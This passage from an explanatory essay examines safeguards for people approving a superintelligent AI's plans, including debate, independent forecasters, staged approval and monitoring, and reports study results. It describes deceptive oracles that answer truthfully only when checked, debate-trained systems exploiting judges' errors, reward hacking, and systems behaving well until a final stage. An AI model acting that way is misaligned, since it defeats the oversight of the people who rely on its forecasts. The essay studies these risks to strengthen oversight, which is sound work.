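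Bostrom explains why the precedents might not carry over. If checking an oracle's answers takes a lot of work, people can check a random sample, and if all of those are correct, they can trust most of the others. But a deceptive oracle might answer truthfully only when it expected that people could check, so its perfect record would not be evidence that the forecasts that matter most are true.

### AI assistants that explain and criticise

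Another AI system could help the approver with all these problems by explaining the plan, searching it for flaws or arguing against it. Judging a solution is sometimes much easier than finding one. Bostrom's example is a mathematical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check even if finding it took insight far beyond any human's. No such procedure can check a forecast about electricity bills, so the minister would have to decide which system to believe.

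Simple help of this kind has had disappointing results. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people on difficult questions outside their expertise, using a version of GPT-4. In the first of its two studies, 192 people discussed questions with the model, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no difference to their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when an approver most needs help.

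In the second study, people checked the model's answers by searching online, and half of them also had the model's advice on how to check. The advice didn't help overall. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. A minister who spends a weekend checking the grid forecast might become more confident in it even if it is wrong.

Earlier research had seemed more promising, because people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that these people had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not. They could answer what they knew and defer to the model on the rest. This advantage shrinks as models learn more, and people working with a superintelligence might have little of it.

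A review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 fits this explanation. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so it may not apply to newer systems. *READY or Not* (2026), a work on deploying AI agents, cites further evidence that the model's explanations are not enough to make people and AI together do better than either alone.

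These averages measure correct answers. When harmful plans are rare, a minister who approves every plan will be right nearly every time, so an assistant is useful for approval only if it helps her recognize which plans to reject.

### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when a capable opponent is looking for its flaws. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and questions about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and the judge then chose between two statements, one true and one false. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which could be the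 false one.

| Who judged, and with what help | Correct before | Correct after | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| One person, after a debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| One person, after talking to a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Several people using a weighted vote, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
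| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No, but possibly worse |

Debate clearly helped the judges, but their accuracy was low to begin with. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, and guessing would have been right half the time. After the debate, individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right, so an approver could choose to approve a plan only when she felt sure.

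Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but their test does not support this, because a change of that size could easily be due to chance. This matters because a minister might hear a good debate about the transmission line and still be wrong about electricity prices.

People did best with weighted voting, in which some judges' votes count for more than others'. Discussion among judges was riskier. In panels of similar judges, a minority member who was right gave way more often than one who was wrong, even though those who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. If the same happens among officials, a committee of engineers from one ministry could talk its best member out of a correct objection.

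Some debates lead most people to the wrong answer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges decided debates about four mystery stories after researchers had introduced a bias. They were right 72% of the time about one story and 29% about another. Judges who focused mainly on who had the opportunity to commit the act were right 41% of the time. Some kinds of reasoning worked better than others, but none protected judges from the bias. A superintelligence could look for arguments that exploit these weaknesses.

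Training may make this better or worse. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which debate training made systems more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's errors. In another experiment that year, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers intended. Nobody has tested debate between systems as far beyond people as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined.

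### Independent forecasters

Bostrom suggests asking several oracles that cannot communicate with each other. Deceptive oracles might find it hard to choose the same lie, because a question has many false answers and only one true one. If the oracles all give the same forecast, their agreement is some evidence that it is correct.

Agreement between oracles is weak evidence if they share training data and make the same mistakes. It is weaker still if their training rewarded them for winning approval, because they can then agree without communicating by each giving the answer most likely to please the minister. An independent forecaster should therefore be trained differently and rewarded for accurate predictions.

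Human specialists could check parts of a forecast that none of them understands as a whole. A hydrologist might be able to rule out one prediction about the valley without knowing which of the others is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops ways to estimate an AI's accuracy from such limited judgements. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the AI then has a one-in-three chance of being the one ruled out. If specialists reject 5% of the AI's answers, about 15% of all its answers are wrong.

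This works for a large number of questions and estimates an average, so it cannot show that one particular plan is safe. It also depends on specialists knowing enough to rule something out.

### Approval in stages

A large plan may be safer if people approve it one part at a time. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system, similar to Bostrom's genie, that follows limited orders that it can complete with limited effort and resources. The system can ask its user questions before and during each task. The minister could approve new prices in one region, measure the results for a year, and then decide about the rest.

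Approving a plan in stages turns one irreversible decision into several smaller ones and gives forecasters a record that auditors can check. But Arbital points out that the system can ask about an ambiguity only if it recognises one. Some plans are also hard to divide. A half-built transmission line carries no electricity, and by that point the minister will be reluctant to stop. A patient, deceptive system could behave well until the final stage.

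Stages also take time. *Superintelligence 15* notes that an AI that has to wait for people might lose out to more autonomous rivals, even if waiting does little harm compared with a catastrophe. A government could require stages from every company in its own country, but not easily from companies elsewhere.

### Approving principles instead of outcomes

People might understand a short set of rules better than a full forecast of a plan's consequences. The minister could require that no plan destroy more than 50 hectares of woodland, cut power to a clinic or prevent a later government from changing course. Citizens could debate these rules for months, and the same rules would apply to many plans.

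Yudkowsky describes a possible future that runs on background rules few enough for people to learn and clear enough for them to predict what will happen. But he kept such rules out of his starting design because they would be guesses and hard to remove once built in. He expected that if he wrote down ten basic rights, at least three would be wrong.

People who approve only principles can also be surprised by the results, as Marjorie Taylor Greene was by the 2025 budget bill. A forecast can reveal such results beforehand, so it makes sense to approve principles first and then use previews to check what they lead to, provided that people who reject an outcome go back to the principles instead of letting the minister adjust one outcome at a time.

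### Which safeguards survive

The table sets six safeguards from medicine, legislatures and environmental law against the five differences. "Partly" means the safeguard works only under the condition given.

| Safeguard | The preview aims to win approval | It omits what matters | It changes what people want | One approval binds everyone | The result is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested comprehension, for example by teach-back | Partly, if someone else writes the questions | No, she can understand a summary and miss the omission | Partly, it shows that she understood but not what swayed her | Partly, it can test the approver but not everyone affected | Yes, the test comes first |
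| Layover | Partly, if critics have capable AI of their own | Partly, if critics can examine more than the summary | Yes, first reactions have time to settle | Yes, people affected have time to object | Yes, the delay comes first |
| An independent author | Yes, if the author gains nothing from approval | Partly, if the author can find the missing facts | Partly, a second account can reveal slanted presentation | No, an accurate forecast gives nobody authority | Yes, a second forecast can come first |
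| Stated alternatives | Partly, if the system does not choose them all | Partly, a comparison can expose a hidden cost | Partly, if people see them in different orders | Partly, if those affected help choose | Yes, if one of them is a reversible option |
| Monitoring | Partly, if the system cannot influence the instruments | Partly, if someone measures the right thing | No, it records results, not whether people's wishes were their own | Partly, people affected can report harm | No, unless the plan has stages |
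| The right to withdraw | No, a system with bad aims may ignore it | Partly, if the omission comes to light in time | Yes, people can change their minds again | No, one person cannot leave a shared future | No, there is nothing left to stop |
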